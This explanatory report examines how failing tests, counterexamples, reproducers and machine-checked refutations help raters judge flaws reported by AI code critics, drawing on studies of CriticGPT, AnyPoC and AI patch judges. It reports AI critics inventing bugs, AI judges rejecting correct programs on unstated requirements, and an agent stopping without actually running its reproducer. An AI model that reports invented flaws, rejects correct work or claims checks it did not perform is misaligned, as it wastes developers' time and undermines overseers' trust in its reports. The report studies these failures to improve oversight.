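# Failing tests, counterexamples and machine-checked refutations as evidence for flaws reported by AI

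## What counts as executable evidence for a claimed flaw?

Programmers and mathematicians use AI systems to look for mistakes in their work. Such a system, called a *critic*, reads a program, a change to a program or a mathematical argument and reports possible flaws. Each report of a flaw is a *flag*, and a *rater* decides whether the flaw is real. The rater may be a developer deciding whether to change the code, a contractor who grades answers for an AI company, a volunteer who maintains an open-source library, or another AI model that automatically approves or blocks changes.

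A flag may point to a *true flaw*, which the work really has, or a *false flaw*, which exists only in the report. Telling them apart is hard when the rater knows less than the critic, as is now common. The critic may have searched the whole codebase, while the rater has the changed lines, a paragraph of explanation and little time. If the critic provides only that paragraph, the flag rests on a *prose critique*, and the rater must follow the argument or trust the critic. A critic can also attach *executable evidence*, an artifact that the rater can run or check with a program.

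### The forms it takes

For code, the most familiar form is the *unit test*, a few lines that call one function with chosen inputs and compare the result with an expected one. The comparison is an *assertion*, a statement that stops the program with an error if a condition does not hold. If the test fails when the rater runs it, the rater knows that the function did not do what the critic expected, but still has to check whether that expectation was right. Assertions can also be used without a unit test, to state a condition that every result of a function must meet, such as that a returned list is sorted. The rater can compare the condition with the function's description, or run the function on many inputs to see whether the condition ever fails.

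A *counterexample* is a single case that contradicts a general claim. For example, the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n holds from n = 0 to 39 but fails at n = 40, where the expression equals 1,681, or 41 × 41. A rater who could not have found that case can still confirm it with one multiplication. In code, the counterpart is an input on which the program misbehaves, and the term *witness* covers both.

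Triggering a flaw in a large system often takes more than one function call. A *reproducer* is a script, a series of commands or a specially built input file meant to trigger the flaw in the running system. Security researchers call it a proof of concept. *AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a browser bug may need a script that drives several processes at once, while a compiler bug may need a specially written piece of code to compile. The rater runs the reproducer on a copy of the software, checks for the crash or wrong output, and then considers whether ordinary use could ever cause the same failure.

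A *machine-checked refutation* is a proof that a mathematical claim is false, written in a formal language so that a program, called a proof checker, can verify every step. The rater runs the checker, which accepts the proof or stops at the step that fails. The rater still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it is the claim the author made.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, trace the principle behind all of these to 1990s work on proof-carrying code, in which an untrusted program comes with a certificate that the recipient can check mechanically, so nobody has to trust the producer. In their study of reviewers of AI-written code, they distinguish testimony, which is the coding agent's own text, from grounded evidence, which rests on a check that the reviewing side ran itself. They count test output in the agent's own record as testimony.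 By that standard, a critic's remark that it "ran a test and saw it fail" is also testimony until the rater, or someone the rater trusts, runs the test again.

### Two flags, one of them false

QuixBugs is a collection of small programs for testing automatic repair tools. It came out of a contest in which programmers had one minute to fix a one-line bug, as *How Small is Enough?* (2025) recounts, and its 40 programs are all classic algorithms. One of them should compute the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both:

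```python
def gcd(a, b):
    if b == 0:
        return a
    return gcd(a % b, b)
```

The expression `a % b` is the remainder when a is divided by b. The last line should read `gcd(b, a % b)`. As written, b never changes, so the function reaches its stopping case only if b starts at 0. The call `gcd(35, 21)` should return 7, but it leads to `gcd(14, 21)`. Because 14 divided by 21 leaves 14, that call repeats itself until Python raises a recursion error.

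The other function is correct. It is adapted from an example that Kaufman, Murali and colleagues give in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026):

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    """Return the sorted unique common elements of two lists."""
    return sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
```

Suppose that a critic flags both. Each flag could reach the rater in any of three forms:

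| Form | Flag on `gcd` (true flaw) | Flag on `common` (false flaw) |
|---|---|---|
| Bare flag | This function is wrong. | This function is wrong. |
| Prose critique | The recursive call passes b on unchanged. gcd(35, 21) calls gcd(14, 21), which then calls itself without end. | The function loses duplicates. It turns both lists into sets, so a 1 that occurs twice in the first list comes back once. |
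| Failing test | `assert gcd(35, 21) == 7` | `assert common([1, 1, 2], [1, 4]) == [1, 1]` |
| What the rater sees on running the test | RecursionError: the function never finishes | AssertionError: the function returned [1] |

The bare flags are indistinguishable, so a rater can only go by how often this critic has been right before. The prose critiques give the rater more to work with, but the false one is convincing. Its description of what the code does is entirely accurate, and its mistake is the unstated premise that duplicates should survive. A rater who checks the critique line by line against the code will find no error.

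Both tests fail, so failure alone does not separate the flags either. But the rater can see the critic's premise in each test, to the right of the equals signs. For `gcd`, the rater has to decide whether 7 is the greatest common divisor of 35 and 21, which takes simple arithmetic (5 × 7 and 3 × 7) and no understanding of recursion. For `common`, the rater has to decide whether the answer should be [1, 1], and the word "unique" in the description settles that. The dispute is now about the expected result rather than the code, and resolving it requires an *oracle*, a source of correct answers independent of the code under suspicion.

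A concrete failure can also lead an AI model to reverse its judgment. In *An Analysis of the Automatic Bug Fixing Performance of ChatGPT* (2023), Sobania, Hanna and colleagues tested ChatGPT on QuixBugs, and its first response was that the broken `gcd` "appears to be implemented correctly". After they replied with one failing input, 4 and 5, and the error message, ChatGPT explained the endless recursion and repaired it. Across QuixBugs, giving one such hint per unsolved problem raised the number of repaired programs from 19 to 31 of 40. Some of that gain may come from the extra attempt, since ChatGPT's answers varied considerably from run to run. The study also tested repair, not the assessment of flaws reported by someone else. Current models can catch a bug this small without a hint. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) opens with Claude Haiku rejecting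 the same function, tracing the 35-and-21 case and supplying a fix that returns 7.

### Two ways for a rater to be wrong

A rater can dismiss a true flaw or accept a false one, and it takes two numbers to keep track of both:

- *confirmation rate* = P(rater accepts the flag | the flaw is true)
- *false-confirmation rate* = P(rater accepts the flag | the flaw is false)

Neither the rate at which a rater confirms true flaws nor the rate at which they confirm false ones means much alone. For example, a rater who accepts every flag confirms all the true flaws. How far a developer can trust a confirmed flag also depends on how many of the critic's flags were true to start with. If 20 of 100 flags are true, and a rater confirms 90% of the true flaws and 30% of the false ones, the developer receives 18 real bugs and 24 false reports. If better evidence cuts the false-confirmation rate to 5% and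 changes nothing else, the false reports drop to 4.

The costs are not symmetrical either. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, who built a code reviewer at OpenAI, wanted it to report findings that score well on

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

where each C is a cost. A true finding saves the damage that the bug would have done, but every finding, true or false, uses up some of a person's time. Executable evidence could help through the middle term, by making the check cheaper. It could also help through the probabilities, if a critic that has to produce a failing test drops the claims it cannot back up.

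Few researchers have measured confirmation rates directly. Far more often, they give a judge a whole program and ask whether it is correct. The two rates are then the *catch rate*, the share of defective programs that the judge rejects, and *false rejection*, the share of correct programs that it rejects. Guo and colleagues call them catch and over-rejection, while Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, report false alarms and "false success", the share of wrong programs accepted, which equals one minus the catch rate.

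A false rejection corresponds fairly well to confirming a false flaw, because a correct program has no true flaws and a rater who rejects it because of a flag has confirmed a false one. But the labels that mark programs as correct can be wrong. Farrag found defects in 79 programs that had already passed an audit of their benchmark labels, so a reviewer who "falsely" rejects such a program may have seen a real bug.

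The catch rate translates less well. Suppose a critic of the broken `gcd` flags only that it lacks a check for text inputs, which nobody asked for. A rater who accepts that flag and rejects the program scores a catch, although the flaw was false and the endless recursion is still there. A rater who rightly dismisses the flag but passes the program scores a miss. How often this happens depends on the setting. Shen and colleagues had three Claude models, each at three levels of effort, review 90 patches to the web framework Django, 55 of them wrong. The reviewers could write and run their own tests. In most of the 205 reviews that rejected a wrong patch, the reviewer had named a defect that the stronger hidden tests also exposed, so a catch in that experiment usually meant that the reviewer had found a real defect. However, AI models classified those reviews, and no person checked the classifications.

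### From prose to running code

The best-known early critic for code, CriticGPT, wrote its criticism in prose and produced nothing that could be run. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) described it in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. OpenAI made it from a GPT-4-family model to help the contractors whose ratings train ChatGPT. Given a question and an answer containing code, it quoted passages from the answer and attached a comment to each.

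To get bugs with a known location, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. Each contractor described the bug as if reporting it in code review, checked that an existing AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Finally, they searched over 28 sampled critiques per program, with an adjustable bonus for critiques that raised more points.

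Contractors compared four critiques side by side without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one in 63% of comparisons on bugs that had occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code. The human critics reported a median of five years' Python experience, took around fifty minutes per example and could run the code. Critiques by people who started from CriticGPT's draft beat those by unaided people 60% of the time. This appears to be the source of the statement in OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that people with the critic's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time".

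Those percentages show which critique contractors judged better when they already had a description of the real bug, so they are not confirmation rates. McAleese and colleagues had good reason to provide the description. Without it, contractors often disagreed about which critique was better, and the researchers worried that contractors might struggle to validate critiques that "make obscure claims". Raters in the field have no such description, so they face the same difficulties.

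CriticGPT also invented bugs, much more often than people did but less often than ChatGPT did when asked for a critique. With a larger length bonus, CriticGPT caught more real problems but also invented more. Critiques by a person working with CriticGPT were about as comprehensive as the model's alone and contained fewer invented bugs, because contractors deleted many of the model's comments before submitting. People could therefore filter out some false flags, but the experiment does not show what share of the false flags they removed, or what share of the true ones they removed by mistake. In an example from the paper's appendix, CriticGPT commented that a short encryption program's choice of library namespace risked a collision with an outdated package, and that the program failed to handle an authentication tag. Both comments sound like something a careful engineer would write, but McAleese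 and colleagues note that at least one is a hallucination.

One of their side experiments came closer to testing raters. Contractors had twenty minutes to pick the working solution from a pair of answers to a hard programming-contest problem. They could read AI critiques of both answers but could not run the code, and the critiques gave no significant help. The critic, an early version, mostly failed to spot the bugs, so the result is little evidence of whether a *correct* critique would have persuaded anyone.

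Later critics run code. Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice", and their own reviewer can search the whole repository and execute the code it finds. Giving a GPT-5 model those abilities led it to catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms. This makes the critic more accurate but does not necessarily change what the rater receives. Anthropic says in its documentation that ultrareview, a service that uses a group of AI reviewers to check a code change, has independently reproduced every finding it reports. The reproduction may well have happened, but the user receives only a file location and an explanation, and so has to take it on trust.

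Other tools do pass the artifact on. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, from March 2026, describes a security critic that tests its findings in an isolated environment when possible. Given a suitable copy of the customer's system, it can also produce working proofs of concept. AnyPoC, built by Zhao and colleagues, goes furthest. It takes a written bug report from any source, treats it as a hypothesis, and returns either a reproducer or nothing.

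## Why can a runnable artifact settle what an argument cannot?

AnyPoC can afford to return a reproducer or nothing because of the kind of claim a flag makes. Write P(x) for what a program returns on an input x, and S(x) for what it ought to return. Then

- "this program is wrong" means that P(x) ≠ S(x) for at least one allowed input x;
- "this program is correct" means that P(x) = S(x) for every allowed input x.

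One failing input is enough to prove a program wrong. Once a rater has seen the broken `gcd` fail on 35 and 21, its results on other numbers can't change that. But a right answer on one input doesn't prove a program correct, because the other inputs remain untested. Even the broken `gcd` gives the right answer whenever b is 0. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra summarized this by saying that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes an exception. If a function has only finitely many possible inputs, testing all of them does prove it correct.

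A prose critique can establish that a program fails on some input, but only if every step of its reasoning holds, and the rater has to check each step. Running the program on that input replaces most of those steps with an observation. The critic may have tried thousands of inputs to find the failing one, but the rater has to run only that one.

The lack of a reproducer doesn't show that a bug report is wrong. Zhao and colleagues assume that a valid reproducer implies a valid bug report, but not that every valid report has a reproducer. A critic may fail to trigger a real bug because it lacks the right hardware, and some flaws have no concrete example that would demonstrate them.

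### Checking the answer instead of trusting the source

Long before there were AI critics, *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) studied this division of labor in programs that check other programs' answers. A grant abstract on the same problem, archived by Grantome, explains that someone who needs a program's answer on only a few inputs can check those answers instead of proving that the program is always right, which is much harder. Its example is a program that decides whether two graphs (networks of points and links) are identical apart from the labels on their points. If the program also supplies the relabeling, anyone can easily check that it works.

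*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) explains that Blum and Kannan's checkers very probably accept an answer from a program that is right on every input, and very probably reject a wrong answer. If the answer is right but the program errs on other inputs, the checker may do either. So a rejection is strong evidence of a bug somewhere in the program, but the bug may not have affected this answer. Similarly, a test can fail because of a bug other than the one the AI reported.

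McConnell and colleagues want programs to go further and return a certificate with each answer, which a short, separate program can check. For the greatest common divisor g of a and b, the certificate is a pair of whole numbers s and t such that g = s·a + t·b. With 35 and 21, it is

7 = (−1) × 35 + 2 × 21

Any number that divides both 35 and 21 also divides 2 × 21 − 35, which is 7, so no common divisor is larger than 7. Since 7 divides both numbers, it is their greatest common divisor. A rater who doubts the expected value in the test of `gcd` can confirm it this way without running a program.

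A certificate must be easy to check, and a reader must also be able to see easily why a valid one proves the answer. A complete log of the program's own computation fails the second requirement. Anyone can replay the log, but it proves the answer right only if the program is correct, and the program's correctness was already in question.

The idea owes much to a bug report. Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, who co-wrote the paper, had built a software library called LEDA that could test whether a graph can be drawn without any lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had reported as impossible to draw this way, along with a drawing that proved it wrong. Mehlhorn and Näher took some days to find the bug. They then changed the program to output evidence for either answer. It now gives a description of a drawing when the answer is yes, and a part of the graph that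 cannot be drawn without a crossing when the answer is no. The module has 900 lines of code, and the checkers for the two kinds of certificate have 130 in total.

In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) applied the same principle to operating systems with proof-carrying code. The core of the system publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which parts of memory outside code may read or change. Anyone who wants the system to run a program attaches a formal proof that the program obeys the policy. The system checks the proof once and can then run the program without further safety checks. For the small network programs that Necula and Lee tried, checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the main practical difficulty was generating the proof. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula adds that the recipient has to trust only the simple proof checker and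 the soundness of its own policy. If someone tampers with the program, either the check fails or the altered program is still safe.

In proof-carrying code, the recipient decides what counts as safe. Certifying algorithms start from a shared definition, such as that of a greatest common divisor. A failing test from an AI critic is weaker evidence than a safety proof or a certificate, because the critic usually writes both the test and the expected result.

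### From a failing test to a true flaw

A failing artifact therefore proves a flag true only if four conditions hold:

1. It runs as reported.
2. It exercises the real work.
3. It fails because of the claimed defect.
4. Its expected result is right.

The critic's claim alone does not establish the first condition. Zhao and colleagues found that the AI agent writing a reproducer sometimes stopped without running it properly. AnyPoC therefore instructs the agent to rerun the finished reproducer and save the logs. A separate agent then repeats the run.

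An artifact may not test the real code because the critic pasted an altered copy of the function into the test, or replaced a database with a stand-in that behaves differently. It may also call the real code in a way it was never meant to handle. Binary search, for example, finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly discarding half of the list. If someone uses it to look for 3 in the unsorted list [3, 1, 2], it compares 3 with the middle number, 1, discards everything to the left, and reports that 3 is missing. That answer is wrong, but binary search is designed only for sorted lists, so the test has not found a bug. Zhao and colleagues likewise require a reproducer to trigger the bug through realistic use of the system.

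A test can also fail for reasons unrelated to the claimed defect, such as a missing library. Guo and colleagues guard against this when they generate tests for a patch. They run each test on the unpatched code, where it should fail because the requested behavior is missing, and discard it if it fails because of a setup error. A harder case is a test that exposes a real bug other than the one the critic reported, because a developer who follows the critic's explanation may look at the wrong line. One way to check is to apply the critic's proposed fix and run the test again.

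The two flags from the background section compare as follows:

| Condition | Test of `gcd` (true flaw) | Test of `common` (false flaw) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs as reported | Yes: recursion error | Yes: returns [1] |
| Exercises the real work | Yes: the real function, with two positive whole numbers | Yes: the real function, with two ordinary lists |
| Fails because of the claimed defect | Yes: with the last line corrected, the call returns 7 | Yes: turning the lists into sets removes the second 1 |
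| Expected result is right | Yes: 7 is the greatest common divisor | No: the description asks for unique elements, so [1] is correct |

The false flag meets every condition except the last, and no number of reruns would reveal the problem.

### Where the expected result comes from

Deciding what a program should have done is difficult, and this "oracle problem" has its own literature. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) treats an oracle as a procedure that accepts or rejects a program's behavior. It compares this procedure with the ground truth, an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer but that nobody has except in trivial cases. An oracle is *sound* if every behavior it accepts is correct, and *complete* if it accepts every correct behavior.

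Completeness matters when a critic's test fails, because an oracle that accepts all correct behavior rejects only incorrect behavior. The critic's oracle for `common` was incomplete because it rejected a correct answer. Soundness matters when a test passes and someone wants to conclude that the behavior was correct. Barr and colleagues note that oracles cannot, in general, be both sound and complete.

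A formal specification can serve as an oracle, but most software doesn't have one. Testers can sometimes derive an oracle from an earlier version of the program, although this misleads them if the requirements have changed. They can also use a relation between several outputs. For example, a program that computes eˣ should give results for 0.3 and −0.3 that multiply to 1, and a tester can check this without knowing either correct result.

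Crashes are easier to judge, because almost no program is supposed to crash. Barr and colleagues call this an implicit oracle, and the only exceptions they mention are unusual, such as systems built to find crashes. A rater who sees `gcd` call itself until Python stops it knows that something is wrong, even without working out that the answer should be 7. But `common` returns a plausible list, so the rater has to check it against the description.

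If there is no other oracle, a person has to decide, and people make mistakes. Barr and colleagues cite a study in which people judged rules that a tool had inferred from the behavior of Java programs, and misclassified half of the incorrect ones. In another study they cite, people judged test results faster and more accurately when the input strings were readable than when they were arbitrary and machine-generated. A rater can therefore check a critic's report more easily if it shows a failure on 35 and 21 than if it shows the same failure on two forty-digit numbers. Even a good oracle can mislead, though. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, by a longtime teacher of the subject, describes oracles as heuristics that sometimes lead testers to the wrong decision.

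Zhao and colleagues give a real example of a flag that relied on a wrong expectation. A bug report on Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, claimed that one line broke the rules of the Rust language by copying zero bytes from an empty memory address. The line existed and did what the report described. But AnyPoC's analysis agent checked two versions of the Rust documentation, found that the rule had changed, and rejected the report before any work went into a reproducer.

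### How much better evidence could help

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a critic produces 100 flags, of which 40 are true. Raters who see only prose critiques accept 80% of the true flags and 50% of the false ones. Under a stricter policy, raters accept a flag only if it comes with an artifact that they have checked and found convincing, as 65% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones do. Under a third policy, raters accept those flags and then judge the rest by their prose, again accepting 80% of the true ones and 50% of the false ones.

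| Policy | True flags accepted (of 40) | False flags accepted (of 60) | Share of accepted flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose only | 32 | 30 | 52% |
| Convincing artifact required | 26 | 6 | 81% |
| Artifact, otherwise prose | 37.2 | 33 | 53% |

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly an acceptance should change anyone's mind. It is the confirmation rate divided by the false-confirmation rate:

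- for prose, 0.80 / 0.50 = 1.6
- for artifacts, 0.65 / 0.10 = 6.5

Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The original odds that a flag is true are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Acceptance on prose raises them to 1.07, or the 52% in the table, and acceptance on an artifact raises them to 4.33, or 81%. Cutting the false-confirmation rate for artifacts from 10% to 5% would double the ratio to 13. Finding a convincing artifact for every true flag, with the false-confirmation rate still at 10%, would raise the ratio only to 10. With these numbers, the critic's developers would make confirmations more trustworthy by keeping bad artifacts out than by producing more good ones.

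The strict policy misses 14 true flaws, while prose alone would miss 8. The third policy recovers most of those but loses nearly all the gain in precision. Only 14 of the 68 flags without a convincing artifact are true (21%), and the share rises to just 29% among those with a persuasive paragraph. A sensible rater would be more skeptical of these flags than of the original 100, because the missing artifact is evidence against them. How skeptical depends on the kind of flaw. A reported crash bug is suspicious if the critic can't produce a crash, but nobody should expect a failing test for a confusing variable name.

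### When explanations help people decide

The example assumes that raters are much better at telling good artifacts from bad ones than good prose from bad prose. Fok and Weld (2023) give a reason to expect this in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an AI's explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer.

Their main example is a maze. An AI says whether there is a path from the entrance to the exit, and a person has to decide whether it is right. With only a yes or no, the person must trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI also highlights a path, the person can trace it, accept the answer if the path is open, and search the maze only if it is not. The team can then do better than either the person or the AI alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person. However, a highlighted path that runs through a wall doesn't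 prove that the maze has no solution, just as a broken reproducer doesn't prove that there is no bug.

Fok and Weld tabulated 29 experimental comparisons from earlier studies, on tasks such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend or spotting fake reviews. They classified the explanations in five of these as allowing people to verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was also true when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing. Fok and Weld also cite studies in which explanations increased people's trust in the AI whether or not it was right. If prose critiques have this effect on raters, they will raise both the confirmation rate and the false-confirmation rate.

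The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, after the studies' results were already known, and found only five that did. None of the tasks involved judging a reported flaw in code or mathematics.

A serious objection to the theory is that an explanation can help without verifying anything, by exposing an error in the AI's reasoning. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a spot outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to distrust it. Similarly, a rater can dismiss a critique that describes a line of code that isn't there. Fok and Weld accept that this sometimes works, when the error is glaring, but give two reasons why it usually fails. An AI can be wrong for a plausible reason, as in the critique of `common`. It can also be right for a bad reason, and then a rater who spots the bad reasoning may dismiss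 a true flaw.

They also treat verification as a matter of degree. In their view, highlighting 90% of the path through the maze would probably still help, because it leaves so little to check. By that standard, prose and executable evidence are not sharply distinct. The prose critique of `gcd` already named the inputs 35 and 21, so a patient rater could trace the call with pencil and paper, although running a test is faster and leaves less room for error. For `common`, the most useful evidence would be a quotation of the word "unique" from the function's description, which the rater can check by reading one line.

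## Do AI judges decide better when they see execution results?

Fok and Weld's argument implies that a judge who can see what a program did will decide better than one who only reads a description of it. AI models are convenient for testing this because a researcher can show the same model the same program several times and change only the evidence. The main experiments use whole programs or patches rather than flags already raised, so they measure how often the judge catches incorrect code and how often it rejects correct code.

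### More to read, but nothing to check

Guo and colleagues kept the same group of weaker judges and varied what the judges saw. They used 411 records of coding agents trying to resolve reported issues in open-source projects. Each record contains the patch, the agent's steps and sometimes a closing summary. The researchers labeled each patch by running the project's official tests. Of the 154 submissions by GPT-5.4, 101 are defective, as are 44 of the 59 by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other 198 records contain only correct patches and submissions that changed no code.

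Most of GPT-5.4's defects are omissions. In one case, the agent had to make Django reject any value other than True or False in a certain kind of database query. It added a guard, `if self.rhs not in (True, False)`, and a test. But Python treats 1 as equal to True, so the guard still lets 1 through. Because the guard is in the right place and looks correct, a judge will miss the problem unless it accounts for this or runs the code with 1.

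The six judges ranged from Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, to GPT-4.1. Each could accept, reject or answer "uncertain", and the majority of five votes counted. When shown only the patch, they accepted almost everything. Llama accepted all nine omissions in a set of 32 submissions that the researchers had reserved for design decisions. Even with the agent's full record, one of the Qwen models caught only 17% of omissions.

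Next, the researchers used a program to organize each record by matching the changed code to the requirements in the issue and adding unverified warnings about possible gaps. The judges then caught more defects but also rejected more good patches. On the 32 design submissions, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the defects and rejected 86% of the acceptable patches. Llama now rejected the Django patch in all five votes, and one of the notes on that patch was that the comparison could behave surprisingly for 0 and 1. But with the same kind of notes, Llama rejected 76% of GPT-5.4's acceptable patches.

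The researchers then replaced or supplemented the notes with the results of the official tests. They tried two formats, one with the unchecked warnings and one without, and used the design set to pick a format for each judge. These are the results on the other 122 GPT-5.4 submissions, 90 of them defective:

| Judge | Catch rate, unchecked notes | Catch rate, official results | False rejection, unchecked notes | False rejection, official results |
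|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 70% | 98% | 75% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder (32B) | 69% | 96% | 66% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 43% | 91% | 44% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 51% | 100% | 41% | 0% |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 28% | 90% | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 100% | 62% | 0% |

With unchecked notes, most judges rejected good patches nearly as often as bad ones. GPT-4.1 rejected 69% of bad patches and 62% of good ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so its rejection was very weak evidence that a patch was bad. Llama's ratio was below 1, meaning it rejected good patches more often than bad ones. With official results, five of the six judges rejected more of the bad patches and fewer of the good ones, and GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 made no errors. Model size was a poor guide to quality, since the largest open model caught the fewest defects when it had only the notes.

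Guo and colleagues call this result an upper bound, because a real reviewer doesn't have the official tests. The judges also saw results from the same tests that defined the correct labels, so a judge that simply copied the result would have scored 122 out of 122. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well tests find defects, but it does show whether a model can pick out a decisive result and act on it.

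Some models can't interpret execution results reliably. Llama voted five times out of five to reject a correct patch to a PHP tool, although it had been told that both official test suites had passed. It wrote that the relevant tests had failed, even though in most of these votes it quoted the line stating that they had passed. The issue described the old, broken behavior at length, and Llama apparently mistook that description for a test result. It made this kind of mistake on 10 of 61 correct patches in the groups without defective patches, while GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 made it on none. Qwen 2.5 (72B), the exception in the table, made it far more often. The researchers examined 198 of Qwen's false rejections and found that 173 contradicted the evidence it had cited. Explicitly telling Qwen to treat the official results as decisive did not fix the problem. The researchers conclude that when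 a check gives a clear answer, a program should apply it directly instead of asking a small model to read it again.

### When someone has to write the tests

To see how much of the upper bound a real system could reach, Guo and colleagues built a series of checks that needs no official tests:

1. If the agent changed no code, reject the submission.
2. If the patch itself causes an error that a program can detect without running the code, such as an undefined name, reject it.
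3. Have an AI model write a test from the issue and the patch, and keep it only if it first fails on the unpatched code for the right reason (the *fail-on-base check*). Then run it on the patched code. Reject the patch if the test fails and accept it if the test passes.
4. Pass whatever remains to Llama, which may abstain.

On 121 of the held-out submissions, the system reached a verdict 89% of the time. It caught 76% of the defects but rejected 66% of the acceptable patches, and a third of its verdicts were wrong. Since 89 of the 121 submissions were defective, rejecting everything would have been wrong 26% of the time. On the Gemini submissions, 26% of the system's verdicts were wrong, compared with 25% for rejecting everything. Rejecting everything would be useless to a developer, but the comparison shows how far the system was from the upper bound.

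The first three steps settled only 36 of the 121 submissions. The last step left the other 85 to Llama, which caused 19 of the 21 false rejections. When a generated test passed the fail-on-base check and then failed on the patched code, the patch was defective 82% of the time, compared with 74% of all submissions. Such a failure therefore raised the odds of a defect only from about 2.8 to 4.6, a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.6.

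Even the 82% figure is uncertain because it rests on few cases. About 15 of the 36 early verdicts concerned submissions without any code, so automatic error checks and generated tests together settled only about 21. Only two false rejections occurred before the last step. If failing tests caused both, 82% means that 9 of the 11 rejections based on failing tests were correct. About 70% of the submissions that changed code were defective, so a random pick of 11 would include at least 9 defective ones about 30% of the time.

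A passing test was even weaker evidence. Of the patches accepted because a test passed, 30% were acceptable, about the same share as among all submissions that changed code. One test covered only part of the requested behavior, and the patch failed on another part. Other tests checked for more than the issue required, and one of these failed on the project's official fix as well as on the agent's patch.

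The fail-on-base check can't prevent either problem, because it shows that a test fails because the old code lacks something, but not that the test's expected result is right. The researchers expected more faithful test environments to help, so they reran 18 failed tests from the design set in them. The reruns recovered no additional verdicts, because the tests themselves were faulty.

### Reviewers who find fault with correct code

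AI judges also reject good work for reasons other than unchecked notes. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini judged functions without running them. Its verdicts matched the test results for 94% of the functions that failed, but only 52% of those that passed. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that a judge's instructions can make this bias worse.

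Five models judged whether short Python programs met written requirements. Each requirement had a correct program and a buggy one, drawn from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. The first prompt asked only for a verdict, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third, "full" prompt asked for a verdict, an explanation of any fault and a corrected program. GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct HumanEval programs with the first prompt, 59% with the second and 73% with the third. It also stopped accepting buggy HumanEval programs, so the longer prompts made it stricter rather than more accurate.

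Jin and Chen sorted the reasons models gave for 4,190 false rejections. Nearly half were broad claims that the logic was wrong, often without an input that would show the error. Another 14% relied on an unstated requirement, like the complaint that `common` loses duplicates.

In November 2026, Farrag repeated the experiment with six newer models and found the same effect at a smaller size. How much smaller depends on which programs really are correct:

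| Judges and labels | False rejection, verdict only | False rejection, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

For the audited labels, Farrag ran the programs against the strongest public tests and removed those whose labels the tests contradicted or could not assess. Farrag also added Java versions of the HumanEval tasks. The adjudicated labels came from checking disputed programs against their written requirements. Whichever labels were used, the full prompt had little effect on how often judges accepted buggy programs. Under the adjudicated labels, they accepted 1.0% of buggy programs with the short prompt and 0.8% with the full one.

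The audit also found that the original study's MBPP tests defined their assertions but never called them, so every program that loaded counted as passing, including 252 buggy ones. When Farrag called the assertions, none of the buggy programs passed, and 26 of the 533 supposedly correct entries failed.

Stronger tests still missed some defects. All 79 programs that counterexamples later proved defective had passed the audit. One was meant to return the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For 7 it returned 6, but 6 factorial is 720, which is not divisible by 7.

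Many of these 79 were found because AI judges had rejected them. Farrag examined every supposedly correct program that at least one judge had rejected under the full prompt, and found 39 defects that earlier checks had missed. In 29 of those cases, a judge had named the defect. Many of the defects were in Java translations, where large numbers can overflow. Because the search concentrated on rejected programs, there may be more undiscovered defects among those that every judge accepted. If so, the adjudicated rates make the judges look slightly better than they are. The rates also depend on whether programs that fail only at numeric limits count as correct. If most of them do, false rejection rises to 5.0% with the short prompt and 8.7% with the full one.

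### Showing the judge some results, or running its fix

Farrag then tested execution evidence that a real reviewer could have. Many written requirements include a few examples, such as a call and the value it should return. Farrag ran those examples on the program and, before the full prompt's questions, showed the judge the value returned, the value expected and whether they matched.

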